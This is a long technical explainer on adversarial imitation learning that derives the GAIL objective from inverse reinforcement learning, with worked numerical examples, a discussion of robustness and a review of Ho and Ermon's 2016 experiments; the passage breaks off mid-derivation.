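# Adversarial imitation learning: the GAIL game, discriminators that see only states, and how robust they are

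## What is imitation learning, and why set it up as a game?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person or another program. A teacher often finds it easier to demonstrate a behaviour than to engineer it by hand (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods that train the learner through a game. A second program looks for differences between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and the learner adjusts until the second program can no longer find any. The best-known of these methods, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), dates from 2016, but the game is about a decade older.

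One imitation learning problem is teaching a simulated humanoid to walk from recordings of people walking. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) used motion-capture data from Carnegie Mellon University for this kind of problem. Researchers still build test beds for it, such as *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), which has nine humanoids, three skeletal models and four quadrupeds, with motion-capture recordings for every humanoid.

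### States, policies and occupancy measures

At each time step, the humanoid is in some state s, which includes its joint angles and speeds, and takes an action a, which is a set of motor commands. Both can have many dimensions. For a simulated quadruped in *dm_control* (2020), a collection of control tasks, the state has 56 dimensions and the action has 12, three for each leg. After each action, the simulator moves the body to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are called the dynamics. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the expert's policy is written π_E.

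A reward r(s,a) gives each step a score, such as one point for every tick spent upright. Some papers use a cost instead, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. The states, actions, dynamics, reward, discount and distribution of starting states together make up a Markov decision process.

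In reinforcement learning, the learner receives the reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. In imitation learning, it receives an expert's demonstrations instead of the reward, but the true reward still defines success. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) define the imitation gap as the expert's expected return minus the learner's.

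One more definition does most of the work in the theory. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) × [P(s₀=s) + γ P(s₁=s) + γ² P(s₂=s) + …]

A two-state example shows how it behaves. Suppose the humanoid is always either upright or fallen, that it starts upright, and that γ = 0.9. When upright, it can step, which keeps it upright, or lunge, which makes it fall. When fallen, it can push itself up, which takes one tick, or lie still. The expert always steps. Two learners each lunge one time in ten when upright. After a fall, the first lies still forever, while the second pushes itself up at once.

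| Policy | Upright, step | Upright, lunge | Fallen | Return at one point per upright tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Learner that lies still | 4.74 | 0.53 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Learner that gets up | 8.26 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 9.17 |

Each row of frequencies sums to 1/(1−γ), here 10 (up to rounding). Some papers, including *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), multiply the frequencies by 1−γ so that they sum to one and form a probability distribution. Occupancies over single states or over transitions (s,s') work the same way. For example, for the learner that lies still, the state occupancy is 5.26 on "upright" and 4.74 on "fallen".

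The expected return of a policy is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) × r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every possible reward, including the task's unstated one. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) also relies on an older result that only one policy has a given occupancy measure, and that dividing ρ(s,a) by its sum over actions recovers that policy. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's policy, at least in the states the expert visits.

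### Copying the expert's actions

The obvious approach is behavioural cloning, which uses the demonstrations for supervised learning by training the learner to predict the expert's action from the state. The learner needs no simulator or interaction with the world. An early success was ALVINN, a driving system developed at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. Osa and colleagues describe a network with a single hidden layer of five units that mapped a 30-by-32 input image to one of a set of discrete driving actions.

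Cloning cannot tell the two learners in the table apart. It compares actions only in states from the demonstrations, which include no fallen states because the expert never falls. In the demonstrated states the two learners are identical, each wrong one time in ten, so cloning has no reason to prefer the one that gets up. The lecture notes *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) build a similar three-state example and conclude more generally that no purely offline method can tell a policy that recovers from one that does not.

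A real humanoid drifts away from the expert's behavior more gradually. The learner places a foot slightly wrong, which puts its body in a posture a little outside the recordings. Its next prediction is less reliable there, so the next posture is even further from them, and after a few steps the learner is choosing actions in states that the expert's data don't cover.

How much this matters depends on the task and the data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained policies with partial observations to copy an expert, and found cloning competitive on an easier simulated walker but clearly worse than the best method on a humanoid and a dog. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) studied robot policies that commit to several actions before observing again. With only 100 demonstrations, accumulating errors strongly affected the best number of actions to commit to, but otherwise they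 explained only part of the results. Cloning sometimes works, but it is weakest where demonstrations are few and balance is hard, which is roughly the situation of the walking humanoid.

### Guessing what the expert wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for finding such a reward in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified the main difficulty, that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and called it degeneracy.

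Many rewards make the expert optimal in the two-state humanoid example. The reward could give a point for being upright, give a point for the action "step", or only penalize lunges. It could also be zero everywhere, since then every policy is optimal. More data from the same expert does not help identify the reward, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that it remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The choice of reward matters when conditions change. On ice, a reward for being upright and a reward for stepping may make different actions optimal.

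The other difficulty was speed. To test a candidate reward, an IRL algorithm has to find an optimal policy for it, which is a complete reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm then uses the result to revise the reward and has to solve the whole problem again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) point out that this oddly reduces the easier problem of imitation to repeated rounds of a harder one. They prove that in the worst case, with |A| actions and T time steps, the standard algorithms need a number of interactions that grows like |A|^T just to find a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by no more than half the maximum achievable return. With two actions and 50 steps, 2^50 is about 10^15. The proof uses a problem where exploration is as hard as it can be, but repeatedly solving the reinforcement learning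 problem was slow on ordinary problems too.

### The game

Both troubles look different if the goal is only to act as well as the expert and not to name the expert's reward. Write J(π,f) for the expected return of policy π under a reward f. Let one player choose the policy π, and let the other choose f from some set of allowed rewards:

minimise over π, maximise over f: J(π_E,f) − J(π,f)

The second player picks, from a set of allowed rewards, the one on which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the learner tries to make that shortfall small. The game is zero-sum because the second player gains whatever the learner loses. If the set contains the true reward, the imitation gap is at most the worst shortfall over the set, even if we don't know which reward is the true one.

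Go back to the table and allow any reward between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair. The worst reward for either learner pays +1 for stepping while upright and −1 for everything else. Under it, the learner that lies still trails the expert by 10.53 and the learner that gets up trails by 3.49. The game separates two policies that cloning could not. This is because the second player sees where each learner actually ends up, which requires the learner to act in the environment. (How far this goes towards stopping errors from accumulating in general takes a proper bound.)

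A degenerate reward such as a constant makes the expert optimal, but it gives the learner the same score as the expert, so the second player gains nothing by choosing it. Wang and colleagues point out that without the learner's term in the objective, a constant reward would again be a solution.

Finding the worst reward once and training on it is not enough, because the learner can overcorrect. Suppose the expert starts half of its walks with the left foot and half with the right, while the learner always starts with the left. A reward for right-foot starts exposes the difference. But a learner trained to the optimum on that reward always starts with the right, and a reward for left-foot starts then exposes it. Only an even mixture leaves the second player, who picks the reward, with nothing to exploit. A pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone is called a saddle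 point. Algorithms for these games need some way to settle there instead of endlessly adjusting to the latest reward.

### Apprenticeship learning

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) contains most of this setup but does not call it a game. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state. For a car, these might be whether it has just hit something or whether it is in the middle lane. The designer lists the features but does not have to specify their weights. Each policy π has a vector μ(π) of the expected discounted totals of the features, and its return is the inner product w·μ(π), where w is the vector of unknown weights. If the learner's feature vector is within distance ε of the expert's, the learner's return is within ε of the expert's for every w of length at most one.

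Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise run reinforcement learning to the optimum on those weights, add the new policy to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the learner can deal with the left-foot problem by mixing the collected policies, drawing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after a number of iterations that grows roughly as k log k. They also note that the final weights may not be the expert's, but the guarantee depends only on matching feature totals, not on finding the true reward. However, step 4 is still the old inner loop. Their 128-by-128 grid was small enough to solve exactly on every pass, but that isn't feasible for a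 humanoid with dozens of continuous coordinates.

Three years later Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, wrote the problem down as an explicit two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses a mixture of policies ψ, the other chooses feature weights w that are non-negative and sum to one, and the value of the game is

v = max over ψ, min over w: w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(π_E)

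This is the earlier formula with the sign flipped, so the learner now maximises its lead. The order of play does not change the value of such a game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so we can suppose that the second player commits to its weights first. The learner can then play an optimal policy for those weights. No expert does better than an optimal policy, so v cannot be negative, which means the learner can always at least equal the expert.

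It can be positive, and here the two papers differ. Matching the expert's feature totals keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, neither much worse nor much better. Syed and Schapire also ask the designer for the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. If forward speed is good and falling is bad, and some policy is faster and falls less than the expert, then no weighting of these features favours the expert, and the learner should ignore the demonstration to that extent.

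Their algorithm keeps one weight per feature and, after each round, shifts weight towards the features on which the latest policy does worst relative to the expert. With k features, it needs on the order of ln k rounds, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. For a thousand features, that is about a thousand times fewer rounds. Each round still requires computing a near-optimal policy, so the reduction in computation comes only from running fewer inner loops.

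Both methods also depend on the list of features. Ho and Ermon observe that if the expert's real objective lies outside the allowed set, a policy can do better than the expert on every objective in the set and still not resemble the expert. For example, a humanoid scored only on speed and falls might hop. The natural remedy is to let the second player choose from a much richer set of functions, such as all those a neural network can represent. A method for training such a player came from work on image generation.

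### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game between two neural networks. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures, and a discriminator D outputs the probability D(x) that a sample x came from the real data. The discriminator maximises the average of log D(x) on real samples plus the average of log(1−D(x)) on generated ones, and the generator minimises the same quantity. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the densities of real and generated samples. A picture three times as common in the data as in the generator's output therefore gets 0.75. At the saddle point, the two distributions are the same and D is ½ everywhere. In practice, training alternates small updates to the two networks without fully optimising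 either. The convergence proof assumes direct control of the generated distribution, so it no longer applies when a neural network produces that distribution. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the objective then lacks the convex shape that classical minimax theorems require.

GAIL is a generative adversarial network in which the policy and the simulator together act as the generator, and state-action pairs replace pictures. Ho and Ermon derived it from inverse reinforcement learning.

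The second player in all these games is a training device. It affects the policy only through the reward, and engineers can discard it once the policy is good enough. It has no body in the simulator, so it cannot push the humanoid, and the policy never observes it. Syed and Schapire write that "the environment chooses a reward function", but this is a way of planning for the worst case, and the physical environment does not act against the humanoid. So "adversarial" does not mean that the humanoid will stay on its feet when somebody shoves it.

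### What "robust" can mean

Papers nevertheless often describe these methods as robust, but they use the word in several senses, and each needs separate evidence. For example, a humanoid that has learned to recover from stumbles on the training floor may still fall on ice.

- Small errors do not accumulate. Swamy and colleagues credit IRL with this in their 2023 paper, because the learner practises in the environment and meets the consequences of its own mistakes during training.
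- A learned reward survives a change of dynamics. Abbeel and Ng cite the field's presupposition that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If that holds for a learned reward, one could lengthen the humanoid's legs and train it again on the same reward.
- The learner can train in a world unlike the expert's. Here the demonstrations themselves come from other dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues mention mechanical faults, a draining battery, different surface friction and heavier loads as ordinary causes, even between two robots of the same make.
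- Imitation tolerates noise in the sensors or motors.
- Imitation tolerates poor demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, review methods that reduce a suboptimal expert's influence during training, since a faithful copy of a limping walker limps.
- The discriminator ignores distracting features. If every expert video has a grey background and every learner video a blue one, a discriminator can separate them perfectly without looking at the legs.

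## How does inverse reinforcement learning become the GAIL objective?

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward, so getting a policy requires a second stage of reinforcement learning on that reward. Ho and Ermon asked which policy the two stages produce and whether an algorithm could learn it directly. They proved that the policy's occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and that the penalty the designer puts on the reward determines how closeness is measured. One particular penalty turns the problem into a game between a policy and a classifier, which is GAIL.

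The derivation uses costs instead of rewards. E_π[c] denotes the expected discounted total of a cost c(s,a) under policy π, which equals the sum of ρ_π(s,a) × c(s,a) over all state-action pairs.

### Adding an entropy bonus

The derivation starts from maximum causal entropy IRL, a version of IRL due to Brian Ziebart. It assumes that the expert wants low cost but also likes to randomise. The measure of randomness is the causal entropy

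H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)]

which adds up, with discounting, how unpredictable each action is given the current state. A fair coin flip between two actions contributes log 2, about 0.69, and a fixed action contributes nothing.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the entropy bonus lets the model treat an expert's imperfect actions as random mistakes. Without it, a single mistake could rule out every interesting reward. The difference between causal entropy and the entropy of whole trajectories matters when the environment is random. Trajectory entropy also counts the environment's randomness, so a learner maximising it would be drawn to actions with uncertain outcomes, such as stepping onto ice.

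For a given cost c, reinforcement learning now minimises E_π[c] − H(π). If there is only one state and one decision, the optimal π(a) is proportional to e^(−c(a)). For example, if action 2 has a cost log 4 (about 1.386) higher than action 1, the learner takes action 1 four times as often, with probability 0.8 versus 0.2.

IRL looks for the cost under which the expert compares best with this learner:

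maximise over c: −ψ(c) + [min over π: E_π[c] − H(π)] − E_{π_E}[c]

Here c can be any function of state and action, so it has a free value for every state-action pair. With only a few demonstrations, IRL would then overfit, so Ho and Ermon subtract a penalty ψ(c), called the regulariser. They require ψ to be convex, meaning the penalty on the average of two cost functions is never more than the average of their penalties.

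### From policies to occupancy measures

The inner minimisation is awkward when the variable is the policy, because the expected cost is not linear in the policy's probabilities and the problem is not convex. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2022) makes the same point about apprenticeship learning. The humanoid from the earlier example, which is either upright or fallen, shows the non-linearity if γ = 0.9 and it lies still after a fall. It spends 10 discounted ticks upright if it never lunges and 1 if it always lunges. If it lunges half the time, it spends 1.82 ticks upright, whereas a linear relationship would give 5.5.

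Occupancy measures behave better. Suppose somebody flips a coin before each run and uses one of the two extreme policies for the whole run. The average frequencies while upright are 5 for stepping and 0.5 for lunging. Dividing 0.5 by 5.5 gives a single policy, one that lunges one time in eleven, with exactly these frequencies. In general, the average of two policies' occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy, so the set of valid occupancy measures is convex. Linear equations describe it, one for each state:

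Σ_a ρ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') ρ(s',a')

with every ρ(s,a) at least zero and p₀(s) the probability of starting in s. Every visit to a state is either a start or an arrival from a previous state. For the upright state in the coin-flip example, 5.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5.

Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so we can optimize over ρ instead of the policy without changing the problem. The expected cost is then linear in ρ. Ho and Ermon also prove that the causal entropy is strictly concave in ρ, which means that a mixture of two different occupancy measures always has higher entropy than the average of their entropies.

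### Swapping the order of play

With ρ as the variable, the IRL objective is

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ_{s,a} (ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) × c(s,a)

where IRL first minimises over ρ for each c and then maximises over c. This is again a two-player game. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the set of occupancy measures is convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions a minimax theorem applies, as in Syed and Schapire's game, and the order of play does not change the value.

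The solution is a saddle point, a pair (ρ̃, c̃). IRL finds c̃, and running reinforcement learning on c̃ finds ρ̃. The entropy bonus ensures that only one ρ is optimal for c̃. Without it, many policies could be optimal for the same cost, and reinforcement learning might return one that behaves nothing like the expert.

If the order doesn't matter, an algorithm can also let the policy go first and the cost respond. The cost player's best response to a policy is worth

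ψ*(x) = max over c: Σ x(s,a) × c(s,a) − ψ(c), with x = ρ_π − ρ_E

and the two stages of IRL and reinforcement learning collapse into one problem:

minimise over π: −H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E)

The function ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Its input x lists the gaps between how often the learner and the expert visit each state-action pair. The cost player chooses a cost c(s,a) for each pair, adds up the gaps multiplied by their costs, and subtracts ψ(c). The value ψ*(x) is the largest result the cost player can reach this way. The policy is trained to shrink the gaps so that this value is small.

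### Costs as prices

The simplest case is a constant ψ, which does not penalise large costs. If the learner's frequency differs from the expert's on even one state-action pair, the cost player can choose a cost for that pair that makes the gap between the learner's and the expert's expected costs arbitrarily large. The policy must therefore match the expert's occupancy measure exactly, and the problem becomes maximising entropy subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every state-action pair.

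Each such constraint has a dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier, that sets the penalty for violating it. Here the dual variables are the costs c(s,a). If the expert chooses (0.8, 0.2), the right cost difference between the actions is the log 4 from above, because an entropy-seeking learner with that cost difference chooses (0.8, 0.2) even without the constraint. With a smaller difference it would take action 2 too often, and with a larger one too rarely.

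This also explains why the older algorithms are slow. Gleave and Toyer describe maximum causal entropy IRL as dual ascent, which solves exactly for the best policy under the current cost function, adjusts the cost function by one gradient step and repeats. Each exact solve is a slow inner loop of reinforcement learning. The two players can also be updated in other ways. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) treats minimising any convex function of the occupancy measure as a game between a policy player and a cost player, and recovers several known algorithms by changing how each player updates.

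### Three regularisers

A small example shows how much the objective depends on ψ. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which the expert takes with frequencies (0.8, 0.2) and the learner with frequencies (0.5, 0.5). The gaps, learner minus expert, are −0.3 and +0.3.

| Regulariser ψ | What the cost player may choose | Profit ψ* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Any costs, free of charge | Unlimited |
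| Indicator, Abbeel and Ng's class | Weights on features, with length at most 1 | 0.424 |
| Indicator, Syed and Schapire's class | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | 0.3 |
| ψ_GA | Any negative costs, at a charge that depends on the expert's data | −1.285, or 0.101 after adding log 4 |

(The two indicator rows use one feature per action.)

A constant ψ requires exact matching, which is useless with finite data. A few recordings of a humanoid contain a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of posture and motor command, and every other pair has an observed frequency of zero. The learner would have to avoid all of those pairs just because they weren't recorded. Usually no policy can reproduce the recorded frequencies exactly, so the cost player can make the objective arbitrarily large whatever the learner does.

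An indicator regulariser is zero for costs in a chosen class and infinite for all others. It recovers the older apprenticeship learning methods, with an entropy bonus, when the costs are weighted sums of features. If the weight vector has length at most 1, ψ* is the straight-line distance between the learner's and the expert's feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, ψ* is the learner's largest excess cost on any single feature, as in Syed and Schapire. Both methods are manageable in large problems, but they depend on the list of features. If the only feature in the example had the same value for both actions, ψ* would be zero and the learner at (0.5, 0.5) would count as a perfect imitator.

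Ho and Ermon's own regulariser allows any cost function that is negative everywhere:

ψ_GA(c) = E_{π_E}[−c − log(1 − e^c)]

with an infinite penalty if any cost is zero or above. The formula looks arbitrary until one writes the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1. The charge for each expert visit becomes −log D − log(1 − D). Subtracting it from the cost player's winnings cancels two terms and leaves

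ψ_GA*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over D: E_{π_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))]

This is the discriminator's objective in the generative adversarial networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. It is also the ordinary log-likelihood of a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. The cost player can therefore find its best cost by training a classifier. (Ho and Ermon's paper labels the classes the other way round. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, restate the formula with D as the probability of the expert, as here.)

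The best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting it back gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4, where the divergence is

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_E ‖ m), with m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2

and KL(p ‖ m) is the average, over samples from p, of log(p/m). The divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal, so unlike the feature-based distances it never mistakes a different policy for a perfect match. For the divergence and the log 4 to come out exactly like this, the frequencies must sum to one. A conference reviewer of Ho and Ermon noticed that their definition lacks the factor 1−γ that would ensure this. The omission only rescales the objective.

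Ho and Ermon show that the same construction turns any strictly decreasing convex classification loss into a regulariser, and that each loss gives a different measure of divergence. Later researchers have changed ψ for other reasons. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise the squared reward and also penalise the policy for deviating from a reference policy, which amounts to an entropy bonus if the reference is uniform. They prove that the error then shrinks like 1/K + 1/N with K training episodes and N expert trajectories, whereas the error in comparable guarantees for adversarial imitation with general function classes shrinks like 1/√K + 1/√N. However, the faster rate applies to the regularised game at fixed penalty strengths, not to the ordinary imitation gap.

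### The discriminator at work

In the one-state example, the best discriminator outputs 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.615 for action 1 and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286 for action 2. The value of the game is

0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 ≈ −1.285

Adding log 4 ≈ 1.386 to the value of the game gives a divergence of 0.101. Many authors put a factor of one half in front of each KL term, as Kang (2026) does in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. With that factor, the divergence is 0.051, and the value of the game is twice the divergence, minus log 4.

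The policy's cost is log(1 − D), so its reward is −log(1 − D). The reward is 0.956 for action 1 and 0.336 for action 2, so the policy shifts towards action 1, which it was using too little. The table shows how the policy changes, with the best discriminator recomputed each time.

| Learner's frequencies | D for actions 1 and 2 | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.615, 0.286 | 0.956, 0.336 | 0.101 |
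| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.571, 0.333 | 0.847, 0.405 | 0.048 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.693, 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.471, 0.667 | 0.636, 1.099 | 0.020 |

In the last row, the learner has overshot and the rewards push it back. This correction depends on updating the discriminator as the policy changes. A policy that fully optimised the first row's rewards would take action 1 every time, like the walker that overcorrects from left-foot starts to right-foot starts.

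### The algorithm

The full GAIL objective is

min over π, max over D: E_{π_E}[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the entropy bonus. One neural network represents the policy and another represents the discriminator. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises log D on the expert's pairs and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
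3. Take a small policy step that lowers the expected discounted total of log(1 − D), minus λ times the entropy.

The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with log(1 − D) as the cost. It judges each action by the total discounted cost that follows, not just the immediate cost. Suppose a lunge looks much like one of the expert's steps, so the discriminator assigns it a low cost. If the humanoid then lies on the floor for many ticks, in states the expert never visits, the policy step counts the cost of those ticks against the lunge. The learner can do this without a formula for the dynamics, but it has to run the policy and observe the results.

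Ho and Ermon took the policy step with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update. With Jayesh Gupta, they had already used this scheme for apprenticeship learning with linear costs. The limit matters because gradient estimates are noisy and the current discriminator is informative only about policies close to the current one. GAIL needs much less computation than dual ascent because neither player fully solves its problem before the other moves.

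### What the proof assumes

The saddle-point argument assumes finite sets of states and actions, a cost player that can choose any function of them, and exact knowledge of the expert's occupancy measure. In practice, GAIL runs with continuous states, a neural network as the cost player, and only a few recordings of the expert. Another of the 2016 reviewers complained that it was unclear whether the theory carries over to continuous spaces at all.

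The more serious problem, as with other generative adversarial networks, is a lack of convexity. L is convex in the occupancy measure, but the objective is not convex in the policy network's weights or concave in the discriminator's, so the minimax theorem does not guarantee that alternating gradient steps reach the saddle point, or even converge. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for a special case. With two-layer networks, finitely many actions and a particular type of policy update, the learner's worst shortfall against the expert after T iterations, over all the rewards the network can represent, is on the order of 1/√T.

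A smaller problem with the constant-ψ case is that an optimal cost may not exist. If the expert never takes action 2, a learner rewarded for entropy will still take it occasionally at any finite cost, so the cost player can always gain a little by raising that cost. One reviewer asked Ho and Ermon to state Slater's condition, a standard requirement in convex optimisation that excludes such cases.

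### Why no reward is left at the end

Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator is D = 1/2 on every state-action pair they visit. The policy's reward is then log 2 everywhere, and every policy is optimal under a constant reward. This discriminator would therefore give no guidance if it were used to train a new humanoid with longer legs.

The penalty −log D − log(1 − D) leads to the same conclusion. It is lowest at D = 1/2, so when no gaps remain between the learner and the expert, the cost player minimizes the penalty by choosing a constant cost function. A small entropy weight changes this only slightly. With λ = 0.001 in the one-state example, the learner stops at 0.7996 instead of 0.8, and the rewards differ by about 0.001.

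The discriminator from the middle of training isn't the expert's reward either. D/(1 − D) equals ρ_E/ρ_π, so the discriminator's output depends on the current learner as well as the expert. In the last row of the table, action 2 earns nearly twice as much as action 1, although the expert prefers action 1 by four to one. Action 2's reward is high only because the learner currently takes it too rarely. Kang concludes that there is no way to extract the expert's reward from the discriminator without further assumptions about that reward.

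A change to the discriminator's form makes it possible to keep a cost. Maximum entropy IRL assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability e^(−c(τ))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, build this assumption into the discriminator:

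D(τ) = (e^(−c(τ))/Z) / (e^(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

where q(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learner's own policy. The program can calculate q, so the discriminator only has to learn c and Z. They prove that training this discriminator changes c in exactly the same way as an existing IRL algorithm, guided cost learning. The generator's loss also matches, as it equals the learned cost minus the entropy of the policy, up to a constant. Adversarial training and this type of IRL are thus the same procedure.

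In the one-state example, the modified discriminator still outputs 1/2 when the learner matches the expert. But with Z = 1, its internal costs are 0.223 for action 1 and 1.609 for action 2, which again differ by log 4. The learner's part of the ratio is in q, so it no longer distorts the cost. GAIL's discriminator lacks this structure, and Finn and colleagues point out that its cost stays implicit and cannot be recovered. This is fine if the goal is only a policy, as it was for Ho and Ermon. AIRL, a later method, uses a structured discriminator because it is meant to learn a reusable reward.

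### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart, to the hardest, controlling a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 motor commands. For each task, they used TRPO to train an expert on the true cost and sampled trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with their earlier algorithm for the two linear cost classes, using policy networks of the same size throughout. All the methods that interact with the environment were given the same amount of interaction.

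| Task and number of expert trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Abbeel and Ng's costs | Syed and Schapire's costs | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |
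| Reacher, 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | not reported | −67.2 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL reached at least 0.7 in almost every setting. Its most impressive result was on Humanoid, where it performed as well as the expert with the smallest set of demonstrations, while cloning never got above 60% even with three times as many. The linear cost classes stayed at about half the expert's score however much data they had, as one would expect if the features could not express the expert's behavior, and on Ant they did worse than random.

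Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves its tip to a target, was an exception, and cloning matched or beat GAIL. With four trajectories, GAIL was worse than a random policy, while cloning was fairly good. An entropy weight of λ = 0.001 raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still far behind cloning. The two methods were level with 11 trajectories. With 18, cloning was ahead again, though the entropy bonus brought GAIL close. Cloning's usual weakness may matter less on this task, but Ho and Ermon did not investigate why it did so well.

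Reacher was also the only task on which GAIL was trained with the entropy bonus. One reviewer found this odd because entropy plays a large part in the derivation. Omitting the bonus on the other tasks weakens the theory less than it might seem, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence alone reaches its minimum only when the policy's occupancy measure exactly matches the expert's.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs for Reacher and the three classic control tasks, but not for the larger simulated bodies, where the reported spread comes only from repeated trials of a trained policy. They also write that GAIL always beat the other methods on the classic tasks, but in their detailed results the method using Abbeel and Ng's costs scores slightly higher in several settings, such as −99.3 against GAIL's −101.4 on Mountain Car with four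 trajectories. Neither point casts doubt on the Humanoid result, where GAIL wins by a huge margin.

GAIL needed little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. Training the humanoid took 1,500 iterations of 50,000 state-action pairs each, or 75 million pairs, to imitate an expert from about 4,000 pairs. At 50 steps a second, a physical robot would need more than 17 days of continuous operation to collect that many. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost function. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the amount, but did not test this in the paper.

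## Does playing the game stop errors from accumulating?

Unlike cloning, GAIL trains on the states the learner reaches, so the consequences of a mistake show up during training. Theory mostly supports the idea that this helps, but only under certain conditions, and a 2024 analysis of cloning considerably narrowed the theoretical difference between the two methods.

The results are easiest to state for runs of a fixed length H, called the horizon (not to be confused with the entropy H(π)). If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, a learner's total can be at most H points below the expert's.

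### From a solved game to a small gap

Let L(π,f) = [J(π_E,f) − J(π,f)]/H be the learner's average shortfall per step under a reward f. Suppose training ends with a policy π̂ and a reward f̂ from which neither player could gain more than ε/2 by changing alone. Then

max over f: L(π̂,f) ≤ L(π̂,f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L(π_E,f̂) + ε = ε

The first inequality holds because the reward player has little left to gain. The second holds because the learner could have switched to the expert's own policy, whose shortfall is zero under any reward. If the true reward r is among the allowed f, it follows that

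J(π_E,r) − J(π̂,r) ≤ εH

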